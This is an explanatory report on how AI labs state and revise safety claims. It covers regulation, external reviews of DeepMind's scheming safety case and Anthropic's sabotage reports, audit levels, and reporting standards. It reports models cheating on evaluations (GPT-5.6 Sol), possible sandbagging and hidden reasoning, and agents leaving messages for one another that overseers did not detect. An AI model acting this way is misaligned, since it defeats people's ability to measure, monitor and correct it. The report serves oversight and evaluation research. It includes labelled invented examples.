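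The Opus 5.5 system card argues that the model's weaknesses limit its ability to substitute for scarce expertise. This argument closely matches the new wording, but it would have been weaker under the old wording, when the question was whether the model significantly helps. Mowshowitz accepts the new AI research threshold but worries that the weapons threshold now covers only one route to harm. Mowshowitz also argues that labs should honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because the point of such commitments is to agree on the response in advance.

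Anthropic could have reported both verdicts, one under the old wording and one under the new. It did something similar in its August report, when it corrected its February risk rating from very low to low. The February report had ignored the contractor platforms where its biological filters weren't running. Because both ratings cover the same models and date, readers can attribute the difference to the newly discovered gap.

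For misalignment, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" rather than restating the old one. The Next Web quotes its reason as "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". But Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support" the older rating, so readers can't trace the change to any step in the argument.

An outside reviewer can also preserve a record of changes. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the AI research section in Anthropic's February report. One covers the text METR received, and the other accounts for revisions METR expected Anthropic to make. An appendix describes how the two reviews differ, so readers can see that the report was changing after METR assessed it.

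### What the EU and California require

Labs publish most of this voluntarily, but the European Union and California now impose some duties. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Zhu, signatories must assess their safety framework at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.

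Signatories must also give the AI Office a report on each model covered by the Code's safety chapter, in which they justify their conclusion that its risks are acceptable. This requires a developer to make a case for safety, not just list what the model did in tests and leave its full ability open. The developer must also update that case if it has reason to think the justification no longer holds. But the report goes to the regulator, so it helps the public less in comparing one system card with the next.

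California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. If they make a "material modification" to it, a term the law doesn't define, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Neither the EU Code nor the California law requires developers to list every commitment they have changed. Zhu argues that this is the main gap, because a justification can explain why a framework changed without revealing what changed. In the study, the strict silent rate was 60% for the three revisions before the California law took effect and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but they show no drop in the rate.

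Zhu proposes that developers list each material change and its direction. A redline would meet this duty automatically, although a lab could hide an important change among dozens of trivial edits. The duty also wouldn't have covered the missing LAB-Bench caveat, because it would apply to frameworks, not system cards.

The legal duties may not apply to the documents that labs use to reach their verdicts. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles legal requirements in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for regulators and kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. A lab might therefore change a threshold in its main policy without having to justify it under California law, unless it also changed the legal document. Anthropic's changelog for its compliance framework describes four versions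 up to July 2026, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check the log against them.

### Would an overstated assurance break the law?

SB 53 comes closest to regulating the claims themselves. It forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their published framework. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

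An overstated assurance could breach this rule, but it would be hard to prove false if it were vague. Anthropic doesn't attach a probability to "low" or "very low", so a critic can't show that the true risk was higher than those words allow. Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk also differs from the law's. SB 53 covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic's policy uses the term for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence. A lab could therefore be right that catastrophic risk is low by Anthropic's definition even if it isn't low by the law's.

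Anthropic's corrected February rating shows how the exception might work. The company has since judged that its rating of "very low" was wrong. It didn't know about the gap in its filters when it published the rating, which suggests good faith. To decide whether the statement was also reasonable, a court might ask how hard it would have been to check that the filters were running on every platform. If courts treated corrections as admissions of guilt, labs would have a reason not to publish them.

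Dropping a caveat could be riskier for a lab than giving a vague rating. The Claude 4 card came out in May 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so the law wouldn't apply to it. But suppose a lab did the same today, reporting a score below a test's threshold but leaving out its caveat from an earlier card that the test could no longer rule out danger. Although the score would be accurate, a regulator could argue that presenting it as reassurance was misleading, and could cite the earlier card as evidence that the lab knew better. The lab might answer that the omission wasn't material because its verdict rested on other tests. That would be easier to show if it had published how it weighed the tests.

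A claim based on a changed threshold is harder to challenge. "The model does not meet our threshold" is true if the model falls short of the current wording, and Anthropic announced its new wording before the August report. The statement would be easier to challenge if a lab presented its conclusion as unchanged from an earlier report and didn't mention that the threshold had become harder to meet.

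In the EU, the AI Office could question a weak justification in a model report without first proving it false. The AI Act also allows fines for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. If a regulator asked for the old and new versions of a threshold and the verdict under each, it would learn more than a reader can from the August report.

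## What do outside reviewers find when they check a claim of safety?

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Six outside reviewers then spent three months looking for ways the argument could fail, working almost entirely from what DeepMind had made public. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues concluded in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that the test results only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked the abilities it would need to cause such harm.

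### How DeepMind's safety case works

DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation. It then argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them, which is enough if severe harm requires both. This argument also meant DeepMind didn't have to prove that the model's aims were good, which is harder.

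DeepMind cited published research and its own threat analysis to show that both abilities are necessary. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. It then cited the model's low scores on five stealth challenges and eleven situational awareness challenges as evidence that the model lacked these abilities.

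When a claim of safety requires a model to lack only one of two abilities, testing for both adds less protection than it seems to. The claim would be wrong only if the tests overlooked both abilities, but a model that deliberately did badly on one set of tests would probably do badly on the other too.

The reviewers each gave about a day a week. They first read the safety case separately and wrote down their concerns, so that they wouldn't adopt one another's views. They then used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety-critical engineering, to search each claim in the argument for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail even if its evidence is accurate. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to offset a developer's tendency to look for confirmation. They also developed three counter-cases, each a structured argument against something the safety case depends on.

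### Can the tests show that an ability is missing?

In the counter-case about evaluations, the reviewers argue that DeepMind's tests cannot justify a claim that the abilities are absent. They attribute this to the combined effect of several weaknesses rather than to any single test.

DeepMind did not prove that the model was trying to do well. Its situational awareness tests measured only whether the model would use knowledge of its situation to lift constraints on itself, and a model could understand its situation well without doing that. The stealth tests also overlapped, so five of them provided less evidence than five independent tests would have.

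The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind's claim about "the model" covered only the language model or also scaffolding, long-term memory and tools. An employee might use the model for weeks with tools and a growing file of notes, and a poor score without them would be weak evidence of what the model could do with them.

Even a better set of tests would not fully support DeepMind's claim, because tests record behaviour on particular tasks and the claim is that the model lacks certain abilities. Drawing on experience in other industries, Barrett and colleagues conclude that when a system's workings are opaque, behavioural tests alone cannot give enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment decision.

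The reviewers also asked how much more likely the test results would be if DeepMind's claims were true than if they were false. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They gave the same ratings for situational awareness. They didn't put numbers on these judgements, because the estimates would have been too subjective and the tests were not independent.

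This counter-case sets a very high standard. No lab can yet prove that a capable model isn't sandbagging, and the reviewers acknowledge that the gaps reflect the state of the field. They also judged the document as support for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it that way or meant it as research. If it was research, many of the gaps are work still to be done. The "weak" ratings apply in both cases, because they concern what the scores show.

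The safety case may also soon become outdated. DeepMind cites the absence of situational awareness as evidence of safety, but this ability makes an AI product more useful, so the company has a commercial reason to develop it. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state what behaviour would invalidate the argument.

### Oversight and the company around the model

Another counter-case challenges DeepMind's reliance on human oversight. A model works faster and on a larger scale than an employee, it can produce more than people can check, and many copies of it can make the same mistake. Overseers also tire of alerts and come to trust automated systems too much. DeepMind had raised some related doubts itself.

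The reviewers looked for cases in which ordinary oversight had failed without anyone being stealthy. In July 2024, a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a single faulty code change at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

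These examples weaken DeepMind's premise but don't refute it. Knight Capital's loss was less than the $1 billion the reviewers used as a cut-off for severe harm. The CrowdStrike incident passes that cut-off, but DeepMind had elsewhere described severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", which may be a higher bar. DeepMind didn't define severe harm in the safety case, so nobody can settle whether the CrowdStrike incident counts.

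The remaining objection is that product tests alone can never justify deploying a system capable of severe harm. In aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, developers also have to show that their processes and organisation are sound. OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face attack supports this objection, because a staff warning didn't reach the people who restarted the tests, and no test of a model would have revealed that.

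The reviewers praised DeepMind for a clear central claim, thoughtful tests that it released for others to use, and openness about some of the argument's weaknesses. DeepMind clarified the claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. Barrett and colleagues report no rebuttal from the company in their main text.

### METR agrees with Anthropic's conclusions more than its evidence

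For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal critique of it and sample data from alignment tests, and let METR interview key employees. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and found the evidence adequate overall. But it thought Anthropic might be overconfident in claiming that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning. METR argued that this claim might be true for complex tasks, but that a simple thought about a hidden goal might never appear in the model's written reasoning.

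METR found the evidence for the next model weaker. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. It asked them whether modest improvements to scaffolding and tools could let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. After contacting those five, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

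METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several faults in the survey. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so all 16 people could have chosen it even if they thought the chance was 40%. Anthropic also followed up only with the five staff whose answers implied more risk. If two of the other 11 had misread the question in a way that made their answers more reassuring, nobody would have found out. One of the five never directly answered the question, so the correct result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing.

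METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it relied on evidence outside Anthropic's report. METR's own tests suggested that the model wasn't capable enough, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. Public use can be good evidence about a released model, but a lab doesn't have that evidence when it decides whether to release the model.

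METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) makes a similar criticism, finding "very limited evidence upper-bounding" what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. In one case, Anthropic tested whether the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, gave it a hidden place to reason, and called the score "an approximate upper bound". METR expected further training to raise the score. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. Although the mistake had made the model look more dangerous, it left METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in other experiments.

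Anthropic changed its reports in response to METR's reviews. METR listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues in an early version of its 2025 review, and 3 significant and 9 minor issues in the final version. After Anthropic revised the sabotage report in March 2026, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. For the survey, METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to describe the assumed scaffolding improvements as "modest". These corrections improved the arguments but did not change the verdict on sabotage by Opus 4.6, which stayed at "very low but not negligible".

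### What may reviewers publish?

METR's agreements with the companies have gradually given it more freedom to publish.

| METR's work | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|
| Reviews of Anthropic's reports on Opus 4.6, March and May 2026 | Could redact sensitive information or veto the whole review |
| Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Could block conclusions that depended on non-public information |
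| Study of the pace of research at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Could redact any non-public information |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Can require redactions in narrow, agreed categories, but has no veto |

In the first two rows, the companies seem to have made little use of these powers. METR rephrased one minor point at Anthropic's request in March, and reports that OpenAI's review changed none of METR's conclusions. But METR (2026) told readers not to treat the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI would have had the legal right to block some findings.

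Sol's cheating was a bigger problem for that evaluation than the contract. METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. METR relied partly on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI when it judged that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

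METR was also reassured that OpenAI had detected misbehaviour and shared it, reasoning that OpenAI would probably detect worse behaviour too. When METR published this on 26 June, OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for one another for six weeks, and OpenAI didn't understand the extent of it until July. METR could consider only the incidents that OpenAI had found and passed on. It acknowledged that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to check whether models were learning to evade monitoring.

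### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic began to offer access of that kind in 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who get company equipment and workspace. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that the METR team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can redact certain categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, but METR can publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. OpenAI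 announced its own embedded assessments in November.

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially. METR most clearly meets the financial condition. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says it accepts no payment for this work, although companies provide access and free tokens. Anthropic's other large partner is the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in their trusting the technology.

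### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

METR published the first results of its high-access work at Anthropic on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included around fifteen interviews. METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them itself.

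METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" by then. Anthropic's threshold for AI research includes a doubling of the pace of progress, and in August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

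*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording matched the central estimate, but it presented two as an upper limit when Anthropic had privately said the factor could plausibly be higher.

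METR itself estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. An index that combines many benchmarks gave 1.9, while other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

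If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7 rather than 2. If the pace tripled, the same 80% share gives a factor of about 2.1. METR's uncertainty therefore includes values above and below the threshold that Anthropic said it had not reached.

News reports described the finding less precisely. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, but left out the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

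Outsiders can't check METR's estimate in full either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. Readers have the judgement of a group that Anthropic doesn't pay, which is better than having only Anthropic's, but they have to take most of it on trust.

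### When testers don't know what they tested

Most outside testers have far less access than METR. In June 2026, the AI researcher Sayash Kapoor objected that undisclosed filters on Claude Fable 5 left them unable to tell whether the model had failed a task or a filter had blocked it.

Testers can leave visible refusals out of a score or count them separately, but they will record a block they don't know about as a failure and may underestimate the model's capabilities. METR could avoid this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI gave it a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning.

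### How much would an audit prove?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ in what auditors can see and how much they have to rely on the company's word.

At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues described in January 2026 as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly examine a particular system. If that information is accurate, a reader could conclude that the claims about that system held up. At AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more non-public information and examine risks across the company, so a reader could also draw conclusions about the company's practices. METR's embedded team seems closer to AAL-2 than its earlier reviews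 were, though that depends on how much of the company it examines.

At AAL-3, auditors would have to make fewer assumptions. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company, so readers would no longer have to assume it had been honest. Neither level is feasible yet. An audit at any level can go out of date within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and expire when they stop being true.

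Even an AAL-4 audit would not establish that a low score is the most a model can do. It could show that the company reported its tests honestly, but the model may still have hidden its ability, or the testers may have failed to draw it out.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a more basic problem, that companies don't make standardised safety claims an auditor could cleanly verify. A claim of "low" risk is hard to audit because Anthropic attaches no number to it. The claim "not yet by a factor of 2" is easier to audit, and METR was able to challenge it by comparing it with a figure of 1.97.

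## What must a report state for readers to check what its results show?

To check a safety claim, readers need to know what the lab tested, how hard its testers tried, what it concludes, and what result would have changed that conclusion. Several groups of researchers have proposed standards for what labs should report. Most of their questions are about how testers ran a test rather than what the lab takes the result to show.

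### STREAM and the first reports scored against it

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out one detailed standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but not red-teaming or studies of how much a model helps people. McCaslin and colleagues think the standard would be fairly easy to extend to other subjects, such as cybersecurity.

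| Part of STREAM | What a developer has to state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The ability and danger the test concerns, which results would rule the ability in or out, and an example question with an answer |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how the developer checked the grading |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques testers used |
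| Performance | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | How human experts did, or some other point of comparison |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion and the evidence for it, what would falsify it and whether the developer fixed that in advance, a forecast of near-term performance, the time available for interpreting results before release, and any notable disagreements |

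The checklist has 28 criteria. Some are alternatives, such as one set for human graders and another for automated ones, so no more than about 23 apply to a typical test. A scorer marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. A developer gets partial credit for reporting a minimum set of details and full credit for adding all or most of a longer set. The scores cover only how well a test is reported, so a fully described test would score very well even if the test itself were useless.

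In October 2025, three of STREAM's authors applied it to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately before all three met to settle disagreements, and they invited the companies to object. They published the results in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*

| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
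|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more companies, and 8 of those were met fully. The companies could therefore have improved their reports a lot just by copying one another. No report met the other 7, even partly. None included an example question, a full description of elicitation, or a concrete result that would have falsified its conclusions.

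These counts are rough because they treat partial and full credit alike, and because people who had helped write the standard used their own judgement in scoring. All three companies published their reports before STREAM existed, so they weren't trying to meet it. But the researchers chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed, so most others would probably have scored lower.

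Missing details can change how a reader interprets a score. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When researchers added human scores from other papers, the model beat experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, so the model looks better in that comparison than it should.

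OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, using a format in which the model picks one correct option. SecureBio, which developed the test, later gave both models its recommended version, in which they have to find every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format may have hidden the improvement. OpenAI named the format but didn't explain how it might affect the scores. Batalis illustrates how much format can matter by asking readers to name the capital of Laos from memory, then to choose it from a list in which the other three cities are London, Paris and Rome.

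Anthropic reported Opus 4's score on 33 private questions about biological weapons. Without an example, readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked for facts or for planning and reasoning. A lab can black out the dangerous parts of an example, and publishing a single question reveals little of the test.

OpenAI has since published indicative thresholds for its main biology tests of GPT-6 Astra, but readers still don't know what result would have changed its final verdict.

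### Who ran the test, and what does "safer" mean?

Readers also need to know the limits the testers worked under. According to McCaslin and colleagues, the Audit Cards proposal by Staufer and colleagues (2025) recommends reporting any independent review and the limits on an evaluation, such as the testers' computing resources and access to data. METR disclosed one such limit when it reported that it had ten working days of access for its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

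Two other proposals have similar names. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary format meant to make evaluations easier to reproduce and understand, and to hold developers accountable for them. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes how a different elicitation set-up might have changed the scores or rankings, where readers can find the current authoritative version of a report, what assumptions are behind any forecast, and what would falsify that forecast.

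*When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, an essay on system cards, examines how labs draw conclusions from evidence. Its main example is OpenAI's test of how persuasive GPT-4o was. The results differed between media, but OpenAI summarised them with a single "medium" risk label. The essay recommends listing six things beside such a label: what the lab tested, what it compared the result with, the rule for applying the threshold, the state of the mitigations, the attacks it tried, and the remaining uncertainty.

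Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that when Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". If a lab printed that definition next to the claim, readers would know that the claim only compares the models' scores on particular tests.

Anthropic defines a safety evaluation more narrowly than many people do, as a test of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, for instance by giving someone a dangerous drug dose, rather than of its specific capabilities. A low score on a hard biology test would not be a safety result in this sense, although a reader might easily mistake it for one. A lab therefore has to say which kind of test it ran for readers to judge what the result means.

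### Weaker claims for evidence that nobody can review

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose that authors list all their safety claims in a "claim inventory". Their proposal is for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, so it would not bind a lab publishing its own system card, but a lab could use the same inventory.

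Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish descriptive claims, such as a model's score on a benchmark, from normative claims, such as that the model is safe enough. A score becomes part of a normative claim when a report's authors use it to argue that a model should be released, that it falls above or below a threshold, or that its safeguards are adequate. For example, "the model solved 3 of 20 tasks" is descriptive, but adding "and is therefore below our threshold" makes the claim normative.

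For each claim, authors would state the model version tested, the test environment, the tools and safeguards present, and the main uncertainties, including whether the model might have recognised that it was being tested. They would also choose one of three levels of disclosure.

| Tier | When it applies | What authors disclose | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication would not materially raise the risk of misuse or other harm | Enough for others to rerun the test | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
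| Controlled | Publication would be risky, but outsiders can review the material in confidence | The full material to reviewers, and a summary to the public | A strong conclusion, with qualifications |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Context only, never a claim that a model is below a threshold or fit for release |

The restricted tier is the most original part. Its rule, which Vishwarupe and colleagues call "right-scaling", is that authors must weaken a claim if nobody outside can examine the evidence. A lab that keeps a weapons test secret could write that it ran the test and took the result into account, but not that the test showed the model to be below the threshold. This removes some of the advantage of secrecy, because a lab would get less credit for a result that nobody could check.

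The proposal includes an invented submission whose main claim is that a model called Frontier-7B does not exceed a given level of danger on 2,400 internal prompts. A confidential panel finds the claim "adequately supported within the stated scope", with three caveats: the automated grader disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample, the testers had not given the model tools for working as an agent, and nobody had measured the effect of evaluation awareness.

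The last two caveats mean that the result does not establish an upper bound on capability. The panel approved only the limited claim, but the invented paper's title says training brought the danger "Below Critical Capability Threshold" without mentioning those limits. An inventory would work better if the same rules applied to titles, summaries and launch posts.

### Typed claims and defeaters

People who write safety cases separate the claim, the evidence, and the argument that connects them. Suppose the claim is that a model can't help a novice make a weapon, and the evidence is that it solved 3 of 20 tasks. The argument might be that a novice would need help with most of those tasks. Critics who accept the score can then still dispute the argument.

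*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven. One type of argument is comparative, for example that a system is no worse than what people use now. Anthropic's statement that the safeguards on Opus 5.5 were about as robust as those on Fable 5.1 would fit this type.

However, the types don't distinguish between the two readings of a test result. "The model can solve at least 3 tasks" and "the model can't solve more than 7" are both claims about capability, so a lab would have to say whether the claim is a lower or upper bound as well as label its type.

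Lee and colleagues also explain that a safety case for an AI system goes out of date faster than one for an aircraft, because developers discover many of a model's abilities after training it and a supplier may change a model without telling the organisations that use it. They suggest keeping numbered versions of each case in a registry so that overseers can trace what changed.

Reviewers who use the Assurance 2.0 method, as Barrett and colleagues did with DeepMind's safety case, also record defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. A lab can state which assumption each defeater would undermine and whether anyone has answered it. For example, the possibility that the model was not trying would undermine the assumption that a low score reflects low ability. That defeater remains unanswered until the testers have evidence that the model was trying.

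In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic divided its claim about safeguards against misalignment into four parts, which treat threats from internal and external use separately. Critics can therefore dispute one part without rejecting the whole. But Anthropic listed the limitations in a separate section, so readers have to work out which claims each one affects.

### Which proposals cover the meaning of a result?

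The table shows whether each of three proposals covers eight items that a reader would want. The last column combines Lee and colleagues' approach with the use of defeaters in Assurance 2.0.

| Item | STREAM | Claim inventory | Safety-case practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | Yes, as an overall conclusion | Yes, claim by claim | Yes |
| Evidential status | Partly, through the results that would rule an ability in or out | Partly, through the split between descriptive and normative claims | Partly, through types of claim and argument |
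| Model version and mitigation state | Yes | Yes | Only where the argument depends on them |
| Elicitation effort | Yes | Partly, in the scope statement | Only where the argument depends on it |
| Assumptions | No separate item | No separate item, though authors list uncertainties | Yes |
| Result that would have changed the verdict | Yes | Partly, since reviewers may see the threshold and its rationale | Not necessarily |
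| Known defeaters | Partly, through disagreements over the results | Partly, through uncertainties | Yes |
| Date and reason of later changes | No | No | Yes, through versions and a registry |

At most seven of STREAM's 28 criteria concern what a result means, counting the forecast and the time available for interpretation. The other 21 concern how the developer built, ran and scored the test. Similarly, the NeurIPS proposal would add five questions to the conference's checklist, but none is about what result would have changed the authors' conclusion.

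STREAM already requires developers to say what would falsify their conclusions, and none of the three companies had done so. A new standard wouldn't help with that, because labs could have met the existing one. But none of the three proposals has a field in which the lab states whether it is presenting a lower bound, an argued upper bound or an overall judgement.

Labs should be able to easily record later changes to their safety verdicts, because they already record small corrections. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which had misdescribed the training data related to the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-1. It dated the change and explained that the model had trained on public test questions as well as public training questions, though not on the questions behind the reported scores. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected a commitment covering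 "all future models" above a certain level of ability so that it covered "all future frontier models". It printed both wordings and explained that the new one matched its original commitment, so readers can see that adding "frontier" made the commitment cover fewer models.

### A one-page record for an invented test

The following example record is based on these proposals, though none of them prescribes this exact form. The lab, model and numbers are imaginary.

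This example returns to the test of 20 hard biology tasks, of which a model solved 3. This time the lab used a version that almost never refuses and gave it ten attempts at each task. Experts had advised the lab that a model able to solve 8 of the tasks might give a novice meaningful help. Better tools and longer runs had never raised an earlier model's score by more than 3 tasks, so the lab chose 3 as its safety buffer. With a score of 5, the lab could not have ruled out the danger, because adding the buffer would bring the score to 8.

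| Field | Entry on 2 March, the day of release |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | Outside users will not be able to get this model to solve 8 or more of the 20 tasks |
| Evidential status | Argued upper bound. The score of 3 out of 20 is itself a lower bound |
| Model version and mitigation state | Release candidate 4, with further training to stop it from refusing. Input and output filters off. The released model has both protections |
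| Elicitation effort | Ten attempts per task, web search, up to 5 million tokens per attempt, and two rounds of better prompts. No training on correct solutions. With half the tokens, the model solved 2 tasks |
| Assumptions | A1: The model tried its best. A2: The tasks cover the steps that stop most novices. A3: Better tools, longer runs and more attempts would add at most 3 tasks. A4: Nobody steals the model's weights |
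| Result that would have changed the verdict | 5 or more tasks solved. The lab set this figure on 10 January, before testing |
| Known defeaters | D1: The score was still rising at the largest token budget (open, threatens A3). D2: Ten failures at a task leave a possible success rate of up to 26% per attempt (open, threatens A3). D3: The model may have recognised the test (open, threatens A1). D4: A filter may have blocked some answers (answered: the testers confirmed that all filters were off) |
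| Later changes | None |

Readers can see that the score alone doesn't establish the lab's claim, which also depends heavily on A3, the assumption about the buffer. Two of the three open defeaters could undermine that assumption. A sceptic who thinks a buffer of 3 is too small can object on the day of release, without waiting for something to go wrong.

Now suppose that on 20 May an outside tester connects the model to a program for planning laboratory work and lets it run longer. It solves 9 of the 20 tasks. Four days later, the lab updates the record and leaves the March entries in place.

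| Field | Entry on 24 May |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | The March claim is withdrawn. The model can solve at least 9 of the 20 tasks |
| Evidential status | Lower bound |
| Model version and mitigation state | Same version as in March, with filters off |
| Elicitation effort | Adds the planning program and a budget of 20 million tokens per attempt |
| Assumptions | A3 was false, because the new set-up added 6 tasks. The result does not test A2 or A4, and leaves A1 uncertain |
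| Result that would have changed the verdict | The March figure of 5 was too high. With a buffer of 6, it would have been 2 |
| Known defeaters | D1 was a real problem. D2 and D3 remain open |
| Later changes | 24 May: The lab withdraws its verdict because of the outside test on 20 May. It can't rule out meaningful help to novices and applies stronger protections as a precaution |

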